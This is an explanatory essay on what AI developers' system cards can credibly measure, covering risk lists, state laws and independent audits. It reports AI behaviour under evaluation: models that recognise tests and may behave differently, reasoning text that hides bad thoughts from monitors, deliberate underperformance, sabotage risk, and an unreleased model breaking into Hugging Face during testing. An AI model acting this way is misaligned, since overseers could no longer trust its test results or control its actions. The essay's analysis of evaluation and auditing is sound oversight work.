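# Which AI risks a developer's own system card cannot credibly measure

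## What system cards report and what makes a measurement credible

A system card is a report that an AI company's own staff write about a model and publish on or near the day of its release. It describes what the model can do, which dangers the company tested for, how the model performed on those tests, and what safeguards the company has added, such as filters on dangerous requests or limits on who may use the model. Google calls its reports model cards, and in practice the two names overlap.

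For most new models, the system card is the fullest public evidence about safety. How much the card can establish depends on the risk. A company can test whether its model gives useful help to someone building a weapon. It is much less clear that the company can measure how much a country's hospitals depend on the model, or whether the company has become powerful enough to exploit its customers. It may lack the data, an unfavorable result may cost it money, and the risk may not be a property of the model.

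### From one page to three hundred

The idea of a system card began with *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu, Zaldivar et al., 2019), which proposed releasing every machine-learning model with a short document. The proposal was meant for narrow systems. One worked example was a classifier that decides whether a face in a photograph is smiling. Its card took up about a page and broke down error rates by age and gender, because a good average can hide poor performance for one group. It also covered intended use, data and ethical considerations.

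OpenAI expanded the form with the system card, which covers the safeguards around a model as well as the model itself. It published one with its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022, and its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) ran to about sixty pages. The safeguards matter when interpreting findings about Anthropic's newest pair of products. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents both as the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology; organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. A finding about what the model can do applies to both products, but a finding about what a member of the public can get out of it applies only to Fable.

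Anthropic's June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was 319 pages long, and its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, was more than 200. A smile detector has only one task to test, whereas a general-purpose model needs new tests for each new ability. Some jurisdictions also now require developers to publish safety information. New cards appear often, too. Anthropic published at least four between June and November 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists more than fifty, including sixteen Gemini cards dated 2026.

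Companies edit system cards after publishing them. Two days after Anthropic released its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it corrected the model name in some charts and added a credit for an outside group's part in a biology test. These corrections were small, but readers who quote a card should note which version they used.

### What the current cards cover

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) goes through Anthropic's newest system card section by section. The card first summarizes the model's training, then reports evaluations under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safeguards a model needs at each level of danger. The next sections cover cybersecurity, harmful requests, and the model's conduct as an agent that carries out tasks by itself. The longest part covers alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the goals its developers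 intended. Nineteen of Mowshowitz's 37 headings fall there, including those on cheating during training, escapes from test environments, and honesty. The card also assesses the model's welfare.

In one biology exercise from that card, experts used the model on two research scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths, and graders scored their reports. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the slightly older Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of 16 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the company's second biology threshold. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but objects to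 the method, because Anthropic gathers a lot of data but it is unclear what higher number would have changed the answer.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 comes closer to measuring social harm. The company tested the model on user wellbeing, mental health, election integrity, surveillance and influence operations. To test influence operations, it scored how well a variant with reduced safety training could plan and run a simulated covert campaign. The variant did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. A commercial interest does not always keep bad results out of a card. Anthropic also reported that Opus 5.5, acting as an agent without the extra safeguards used in the real product, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared.

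OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on alignment, with honeypot tests that give the model a tempting chance to misbehave, and a section on the model's reasoning about how it will be graded. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI reports that Astra handles requests to plan violent attacks or commit fraud more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and applies age limits more consistently for users under 18. Some of the test requests came from real use of OpenAI's products. Google updated its card for Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), model cards are meant to provide essential information on the company's models, including known limitations, mitigation approaches and safety performance.

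| Card | What the developer tests or describes | Where it comes closest to market power, dependence or downstream misuse |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4, March 2023 | False statements, harmful content, weapons, privacy, cybersecurity, risky autonomous behaviour | Prose sections on economic impacts, on racing between developers and on overreliance |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Weapons, automated AI research, cybersecurity, harmful requests, conduct as an agent | Dependence: user wellbeing and mental health. Misuse: surveillance, elections, a simulated influence campaign |
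| Anthropic, Fable and Mythos 5.2, November 2026, as Mowshowitz outlines it | The same areas, with a long alignment part and a welfare assessment | Misuse: malicious influence campaigns, harmful uploads to public software registries |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Alignment, honeypots, reasoning about graders, harmful requests | Misuse: fraud and attack planning, partly with requests from real use. Safeguards for minors |
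| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Limitations, mitigations, safety performance | The stated purpose leaves room for all of them under "known limitations" |

System cards cover misuse, but developers mostly test whether a model would help a wrongdoer, which doesn't show how many wrongdoers it has helped or what happened as a result. The cards also cover personal dependence, through conversations about mental health. Testing how a model answers a distressed user is useful, but it doesn't measure how many people rely on the model every day, let alone how many firms do.

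Market power is the hardest risk to find. It appears in none of Mowshowitz's 37 headings, nor among the areas listed at the start of Anthropic's summary of the Opus 5.5 card. This is only weak evidence that the card omits it, because Mowshowitz writes mainly about what has changed since the last card, and a 200-page document could have a paragraph on competitors anywhere. But it does suggest that market power is not a regular subject of the tests.

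In its 2023 GPT-4 system card, OpenAI discussed displaced workers, falling wages, unequal access to the new tools, and changes in industry structure that might follow from control over training data. The card also included a small example of market power. ChatGPT gives one response per query, so a model that always names the same shop when asked for the best bagels in New York could entrench that shop. On overreliance, OpenAI warned that users may trust the model too much, miss its errors and lose skills of their own, and that the danger would probably grow as models became more capable and more widely used. This coverage is broader than anything in the table's later rows, but it was almost entirely discussion. OpenAI offered no figure of its own for any of the economic effects, and promised to keep monitoring them through experiments and surveys. Including these risks in the card does not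 show that the company could have measured them.

### Who runs the test

Most results in a system card come from first-party evaluations, in which a developer runs or reports tests of its own model. In a third-party evaluation, someone else runs the test, with or without special access. The GPT-4 card already included some third-party evaluation. OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became the separate organisation METR, to test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources.

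METR's work on Mythos 5.2 shows how far the two kinds can mix, since the tester was independent but part of its evidence came from Anthropic. METR (2026) assessed how well the model could do AI research and development. It worked without pay, using the same kind of programming interface that customers use and information Anthropic provided in a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. Based partly on that information and partly on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible, METR judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It thought full automation of AI research and development unlikely. METR then drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the text that went into the card.

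A tester's access to information can matter more than who employs the tester. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. A few weeks later, METR published a separate assessment based on much more internal information. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, just under a doubling, and potentially up to 3. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, and Mowshowitz disputes the decision. When an estimate is this close to the threshold, readers have good reason to ask who made it and what records they used.

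### Four conditions for a credible measurement

A measurement in a system card deserves belief to the extent that it meets four conditions.

1. The author can observe the quantity, either directly or through a sample that represents it.
2. The author does not gain by shading the result, or else somebody able to contradict the author checks it.
3. The quantity belongs to the thing under assessment. A rough test is to hold the model fixed and change the world around it. If the number moves, it is not a property of the model alone.
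4. Outsiders can verify the result by repeating the measurement or inspecting the records behind it.

The second and fourth are easy to confuse. An auditor who works under a confidentiality agreement may keep a company from adjusting a number in its favor, but the public still has to trust the auditor.

A developer can credibly report a score on a public benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. It can observe the score because it has the model, the questions and the answers. It gains from a high score, so the second condition holds only because other people can check the result. Checking is cheap. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, so rerunning a benchmark of 1,000 questions, with 1,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens for each, would cost about $408. The score is also a property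 of the model, or nearly so. It depends on settings such as how much effort the model spends on each problem, but outsiders can repeat the test if the developer states those settings. One of the corrections to the Fable 5 card was to the effort level Anthropic had given for the model's best result on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business. What the score means is less certain, because public questions can leak into training data and a model may be recalling answers it has seen.

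The share of a country's hospitals that rely on one model is hard to measure from the developer's own records. Suppose a country has 1,000 hospitals, and 50 have contracts with the developer. Two software firms also build the model into patient-record systems, one serving 300 other hospitals and the second 250 more. Some of those hospitals have never switched the feature on, and one of the firms sends each request to whichever company's model is cheapest that day. The developer's usage logs, its records of how people use the models it hosts, list the two firms as customers but may contain nothing about the hospitals they serve. From its own records, the developer can establish only that somewhere between 5% and 60% of hospitals use the model. Even an exact figure for use would not measure reliance, because somebody would still have to ask each hospital whether it could carry on through a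 week's outage.

A developer would like to report a large share to investors and a small one to a competition authority, so readers cannot correct for the bias by assuming which way it runs. The third condition fails outright because the same model will have different shares in Norway and Kenya, and its share can double in a year without any change to the model. The share is also close to zero on release day, when the card comes out. Outsiders cannot repeat the developer's count because its customer lists are confidential. A health ministry could get a decent answer within months by surveying its hospitals, so the share is measurable, but the developer is poorly placed to measure it. This sort of reliance is close to what researchers call structural risk, which arises from how AI changes markets and institutions rather than from a fault in one system.

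### When the model suspects a test

A result in a system card can be uncertain even when the developer is well placed to measure the risk, because a model can recognise that it is being tested. Alignment takes up more of Anthropic's newest card than any other subject, and nobody has better access to the model than Anthropic. But Anthropic's own investigations found Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to be the most aware of their situation among its recent models, as cheema (2026) notes in the post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

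That makes the first condition harder to meet. Developers want to know how a model behaves when it thinks a situation is real, and a run in which it suspects a test can't show this, even if the model would behave the same way in both cases. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of test runs, and only in runs where it suspects nothing. If it is suspicious in half of the runs, it misbehaves in 2% of the others. If it is suspicious in 90% of them, that rate is 10%. These are worst cases, and suspicion may have no effect. Anthropic asks Claude, in its written principles, to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

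Anthropic has tried to measure the awareness itself, using a method that cheema describes. An automated investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each test transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the awareness connects to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Yet, as cheema objects, the company gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. One way to find out would be to run the same scenarios with the internal signs of suspicion suppressed and compare the results.

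The fallback is to monitor the model in real use, but that is also getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its tests indicate a weakening in several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system. OpenAI revised the Astra card six days after publication. In the change log, it now warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh that absence alongside the remaining failures, the findings on test awareness and the limits of monitoring.

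## The case for developers measuring a short list of severe risks

Outside testers may not handle these difficulties any better than developers do. A model that behaves differently when tested may do so for them too, and they usually have fewer resources. Developers have the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves), their unreleased models and the usage logs, and they employ many of the people who know how to run the tests. This is the main argument for the present arrangement, in which each developer picks a few severe risks, measures them itself and publishes the results.

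### What the developer sees first

In August 2026, for example, OpenAI identified a possible severe risk in Astra, a model it had not yet released. After a few days of internal tests, and drawing on expert assessments, it concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capability, the higher of its two danger levels. It announced this the next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September, after more tests. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. An outsider without the model could not have given that warning. The finding also disrupted some of OpenAI's own work, although a critical rating advertises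 a model's strength as well as its danger.

Access affects the quality of a test as well as its timing. A public product refuses many dangerous requests, so anyone who tests it for weapons knowledge measures the refusals and the knowledge together. OpenAI instead tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available supporting software, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. Even then, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

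Speed is another argument for having developers do the measuring. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It said it therefore needed automated tests that could keep up, with slower expert studies to check that those tests measured the right things. Anthropic published four cards between June and November 2026, about one every six weeks, so a three-month review would describe a model that the company had already replaced.

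Covering more risks would also leave less time and staff to test each one. A serious test needs an account of how the harm would come about, a threshold fixed in advance, and often human participants. The biology exercise in Anthropic's latest card needed 16 participants for each of two scenarios, and its result was still open to dispute. OpenAI writes that it sets a high bar so that the worst risks get "attention commensurate with their magnitude". Anthropic gives a similar reason in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), saying it wants to keep the policy on its most central measures against catastrophe "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face". A card that gave equal space to every social effect of AI would probably look like the economic pages of the GPT-4 card, which contained sensible discussion but no measurements.

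This argument has more to do with attention than with the length of system cards. Cards of 200 or 300 pages already cover subjects outside the short list, such as user wellbeing and the model's own welfare. The listed risks differ in that a bad result can delay a release or force the company to add safeguards.

The claim about staff needs a caveat, because a developer with the best access still decides how many people to assign to using it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

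### How companies choose what to track

OpenAI has published the most explicit rules. It starts from the view that only a few AI capabilities could create new dangers on a very large scale. By severe harm, OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A capability becomes a "Tracked Category", which OpenAI measures for each major release, if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

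1. **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** It can build or adopt tests of capability that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe.** The harm could reach the level just defined.
4. **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 and without frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models.
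5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists.

Three categories qualify: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI requires safeguards before release if a model reaches the "high" threshold in any category, and also during development if it reaches the "critical" threshold.

The same criteria can be applied to market power. If 500 million subscribers each paid $10 a month more than they would in a competitive market, they would overpay by $300 billion over five years. That is large enough to count as severe if overcharges count as damage, though an economist would call most of it a transfer from customers to the company. Market power would still fail the second criterion, because no test of a model's abilities shows what its owner will charge. It would probably also fail the fourth, since overcharging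 is much older than AI, and the fifth, since the harm builds slowly and a regulator could stop it. Dependence comes closer to meeting the criteria, because a sudden outage in hospitals that all rely on one model could do immediate and irreversible harm. It is off the list mainly because capability tests don't track it.

OpenAI also tracked persuasion until April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported the change under a headline saying that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said many of the challenges need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It also pointed to its definition of severe harm, but did not say exactly which criteria persuasion failed. The company kept its rules against using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, continued to investigate influence operations,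 and supported state bills on labelling the origin of media.

Five months later, Google did the opposite and added "harmful manipulation" to its own list, meaning the misuse of models to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". A representative told Axios that the company had developed a new suite of evaluations for this risk, involving human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), still lists the category alongside cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and a combined domain for automated AI research and misalignment. Two well-staffed companies disagreed about whether the same risk belongs on a short list, so the list evidently depends on the company's judgement as well as on the risk.

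Google analyses the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then defines the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow one. A model with those capabilities has reached a "Critical Capability Level". In April 2026 the company added a lower "Tracked" level for harms that are significant but less than severe. Google may also use information about its own progress to judge whether a model can speed up AI research, because it does not expect other groups to put much more effort into such research than it does.

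Anthropic's policy, now at version 3.4, sets thresholds for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to make new ones. It uses "catastrophic risk" to mean harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It leaves other concerns to Anthropic's usage rules and research on societal impacts.

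Two more of Anthropic's thresholds come close to structural risk. One applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have enough access to sensitive assets to commit sabotage with lasting consequences, so it covers a form of dependence. Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first inside major AI companies, where a developer can observe the reliance directly. The other applies to AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate research in fields where fast progress might upset the global balance of power, such as energy, robotics and weapons. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research. It explains that this field suits the systems' current strengths, could speed up all the other threats, and is "more tractable to assess than capabilities in other domains".

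### How a similar list entered the law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to report on how they apply it. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

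Short accounts of the definition tend to omit half of it. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* quotes the part about serious injury, while OpenAI's compliance document mentions only fatalities. Under the Act, an incident that injured 60 people and killed none would count.

The Act's financial threshold is at least a hundred times lower than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but the two cover much the same kinds of harm. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* observes that much of the Act codifies practices that major companies already claimed to follow. Those practices were widespread by then. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with published policies and lists capability thresholds first among the elements they share. The Act's "single incident" wording also excludes gradual harms, such as a price that rises over five years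 or a skill that a profession slowly loses.

Other states have followed California. The New Republic describes New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act as a replica of California's law that covers the same risk of models evading control. Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026, and *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) calls it the third law in what looks like a deliberately coordinated set. Illinois also requires an independent audit of the developer's work. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that bills in Michigan and Massachusetts have the same focus on implementing and publishing safety frameworks.

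The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act, covers more risks. Signatories must always assess four: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They must also review a broader set of risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and decide which deserve a full assessment. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, gives economic security and concentration of power as examples from this broader set.

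Market power is therefore a risk for signatories to consider under the Code, but they can stop there. In METR's template, a developer selects additional risks based partly on whether they stem from the model's advanced capabilities, and partly on their potential scale, speed and reversibility. A company could reasonably answer that its market position stems from capital, contracts and distribution as much as from the model's capabilities. METR cautions that the template may not fully adhere to the Code, so a regulator might expect more.

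The Code has already put harmful manipulation back on OpenAI's list of risks, though it has been slower to change what OpenAI measures. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to explain how it complies with the Californian and European rules, OpenAI (2026) lists manipulation alongside three other risks. It describes three tiers of increasing capability for each of the others but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

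### Leaving the rest to other laws

OpenAI may well be right about monitoring, and the same reasoning suggests that a system card should report what a model can do, while competition, labour and consumer law should deal with what companies and customers do with it. A competition authority can demand prices and contracts from several developers and their customers at once, but a developer sees only its own. A labour ministry can survey employers regardless of which model they use. A consumer agency can act against a chatbot designed to mislead its users without first deciding whether the model is dangerous. These bodies can also impose remedies, whereas a developer that reported its own excessive market power would still decide what to do about it.

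Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, make a related constitutional argument that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses of AI within their borders. They wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and so has a stake in lighter rules for developers. They also object that many state AI bills, including proposals in California and New York, impose costs far beyond the state, a position that would weaken the legal basis for system cards. Someone can accept that ordinary law should handle harmful uses and still want states to require safety reports.

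The division is convincing for remedies but less so for measurement. Competition law is the right tool for stopping a dominant firm from shutting out rivals, but an authority usually needs a complaint or some other sign of trouble before it opens a case, and the firm holds much of the early evidence. These laws can also fail to cover dependence. If every hospital in a country freely chooses the same good model at a fair price, no company has abused its position or deceived a customer, yet one outage could stop them all. Leaving that risk off the system card is reasonable only if some other body is responsible for counting how many hospitals depend on the same model.

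### What a testable list leaves out

The main objection to the short list is that developers choose its risks by what they can test and control, so it will tend to omit the risks they cannot. OpenAI's second criterion makes this almost explicit, because the company will track a risk only if capability tests can measure it. Anthropic chose to evaluate AI research ahead of energy or weapons research partly for the same reason. Both decisions are sensible for a company with limited staff, but they mean that readers cannot treat a risk's absence from a card as evidence that the risk is small.

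OpenAI keeps a separate list, called "Research Categories", for risks it cannot yet measure well. These are capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but do not meet the five criteria, and the company promises to work on better tests for them. They are currently long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. All of these are things a model might do or help someone do. Better capability tests could move any of them onto the main list, but would not add market power to it.

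A developer can miss a risk even when that risk is on its list. Cyber capability was on OpenAI's list throughout, yet during testing one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that monitoring was not running on that model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Without monitoring, OpenAI's access to the model did not help. OpenAI has since required monitoring for training runs on its most capable models, which takes roughly 20% extra computing. It also announced that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer fits the systems the company builds.

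Defenders of SB 53 reply that the law does not require the public to accept the developer's list as final. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators who act early may entrench bad rules and legislators who wait may leave people exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. It also gives government bodies power to verify the companies' claims. Later rules can then draw on that evidence. The report says that SB 53 should not be the last word, and that California still needs stronger evaluation and better information on serious incidents.

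This is a good answer for the risks the law covers. If companies keep reporting that their models cannot help build weapons, and incidents keep suggesting otherwise, a legislature will have grounds to tighten the rules. Verification is still weak. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the risk reports Anthropic now publishes, which assess the overall danger from its models, but finds that they rely largely on self-reporting.

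The answer works less well for risks outside the definition, because a law that collects evidence about catastrophic incidents will produce little evidence about other risks. After ten years, California might know a great deal about cyberattacks but no more than it does now about how many hospitals could manage without a particular model. The European approach could do slightly better with little extra effort. Under METR's template, developers state in their model cards which risks they considered and why they included or excluded each one. A company that left out concentration of power would then have to give a reason, and a competition authority could check whether it was true.

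## The case for independent auditors inside the company

Checking a developer's reasons usually requires documents the developer does not publish. Some critics of system cards therefore think the main problem is who does the measuring. They want outsiders to go into the company, read its records, test its models and say publicly whether the evidence supports its safety claims.

The fullest version of this position is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched a non-profit the same month to promote the idea, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). AVERI does not mainly plan to carry out audits itself, though Brundage mentions some pilot projects in *The Launch of AVERI*. The idea has spread quickly. The Illinois law signed in July was the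 first state law to require third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that AI labs have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December.

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as both verifying what a company says about safety and security and evaluating the company against outside standards, such as laws and industry practice. The outside standards matter because a company could pass the verification by claiming very little, such as that it "thought about safety" before a release.

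### Why self-assessment falls short

Brundage and colleagues give two reasons for not relying on internal evaluation. Developers have a limited ability to foresee and describe what their systems will do in the outside world, and people who work closely together tend to share assumptions and talk themselves out of doubts. Government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems in systems before release, and the developers then fixed them. An auditor that works with several companies can also check each one for faults it found at the others.

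The other reason is that a developer has to decide whether its model is too dangerous to release while it is also trying to improve the model, release it quickly and win customers. Managers may press safety staff to narrow a test or approve a model early to keep a launch on schedule.

Independent auditors are a good remedy for a developer's bad incentives, but they help less with failures to predict how a model will behave in use. An auditor working in the developer's offices can observe the model's use in a hospital no better than the developer can. The auditor may know more about hospitals, which would help in deciding what to test, but would still lack data on what happens there.

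Brundage and colleagues support the simpler remedy of making companies publish more, but they think it cannot replace access to non-public information. Companies use some models only internally, or give selected customers versions with weaker safeguards, so tests of the public product miss them. Companies also have good reason to withhold details that would help someone get around a safeguard or build a weapon. As systems come to combine several models, a system's final answer will reveal less about how it was produced, and more capable models may deceive testers or underperform on purpose. An auditor can read what the company withheld and tell the public whether it had good reason to do so.

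### Four levels of assurance

"Independently audited" could describe a three-week test or years of continuous inspection. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much the auditor verified and how much it accepted on the company's word.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasibility and rough cost, as estimated in January 2026 |
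|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system through a programming interface, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff. A few weeks to a few months | Most of what the company says, including that its documents match its practice and that it has disclosed the relevant models | Feasible now; $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Part of the model's internal workings; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use; past incidents; staff across several departments. Months at least | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment; $1 million or more |
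| AAL-3, high | All models, including their weights; training data; decisions as the company makes them; anything else the auditor asks for. Several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027; several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Everything above, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips themselves and unannounced inspections by separate teams. Continuous | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to evade the checks or broken well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027; several million dollars a year |

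At AAL-1, an auditor can catch dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork. Catching carelessness in practice, or a company that reports only its most flattering results, requires AAL-2. An AAL-3 auditor should detect most concealment. AAL-4 is for readers who assume the company will cheat whenever it can. Brundage and colleagues envision using it to verify, for example, an agreement between the United States and China.

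They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, for instance those that have had a system within three months of the best during the past year. Price is unlikely to be the obstacle, since an AAL-1 audit for each of the four cards Anthropic published between June and November would have cost between $1.2 million and $2.4 million in total.

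A bigger problem is that audits go out of date quickly, because companies replace their models so often. Brundage and colleagues propose auditing the company as a whole and examining each part as often as it changes. Auditors would review management and security once or twice a year, look at each major release as it happened, and use automated monitoring for settings that change daily. A finding would lapse when the conditions behind it changed. Auditing the whole company also guards against giving a clean report to a well-protected public product while a riskier internal model goes unexamined.

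This is a sensible design, but few people could carry it out. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. Methods are also a constraint, because AI systems are changing faster than the techniques for evaluating them, as Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

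### What METR could and could not check

Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* among the first AAL-1 audits. The report covers sabotage, meaning actions, such as corrupting safety research, that a model takes against its developers' intentions and that contribute to a later catastrophe. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk from Anthropic's deployed models at very low but not fully negligible.

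The review took about ten weeks. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 was below its autonomy threshold. METR also asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant ability.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes in an appendix an exchange that is good evidence for having auditors. Developers monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If training penalises bad thoughts in that text, the model may learn to leave them out, which makes the text less useful as a warning. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked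 again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Someone who had read only the published report would not have known to ask, because Anthropic gave its original answer in a private questionnaire.

METR had to accept other answers that it could not directly verify, including Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into newer models. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the questionnaire, but had spoken to only one by the time it wrote the review. That employee's account had no substantial inconsistencies with the company's. METR agreed that the risk was low, but had three significant disagreements and nine minor ones, down from six and seventeen in an earlier draft.

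METR did a similar review for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, this time in about three weeks. Anthropic had argued that the model could not yet replace a junior researcher, mainly because none of the 16 staff it surveyed thought this would be possible within three months. But five of them had first said it was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) warns that the follow-up may have pressured them. The original answers were in Anthropic's public system card, so a sceptical reader could probably have made this criticism without special access.

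Other parts of the review depended on access, and readers cannot check them. METR dropped one objection, about why the model had become more willing to help with safety research, after Anthropic privately explained the cause, but METR did not publish the explanation. Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review. It did not use that power, and the only redaction was a rewording of one minor point, but METR says it wants to limit such control to redactions in future. Of the four conditions for a credible measurement, METR did more for the second, by adding a check on Anthropic's incentives, than for the fourth, verification by outsiders.

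METR had access to private documents, but it relied partly on what had happened outside the company. It wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

### Anthropic's own position

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of June 2026 proposals to governments, Anthropic (2026) writes that "self-assessment is not enough". It proposes requiring large developers to regularly engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, starting within six months of a law's enactment. The evaluator would have access to unredacted reports and the most capable models, get reasonable answers to its questions, and publish a review. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise generally publish what it liked, including complaints about the developer's conduct. These terms would largely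 rule out a veto like the one Anthropic held over METR's review three months before the framework.

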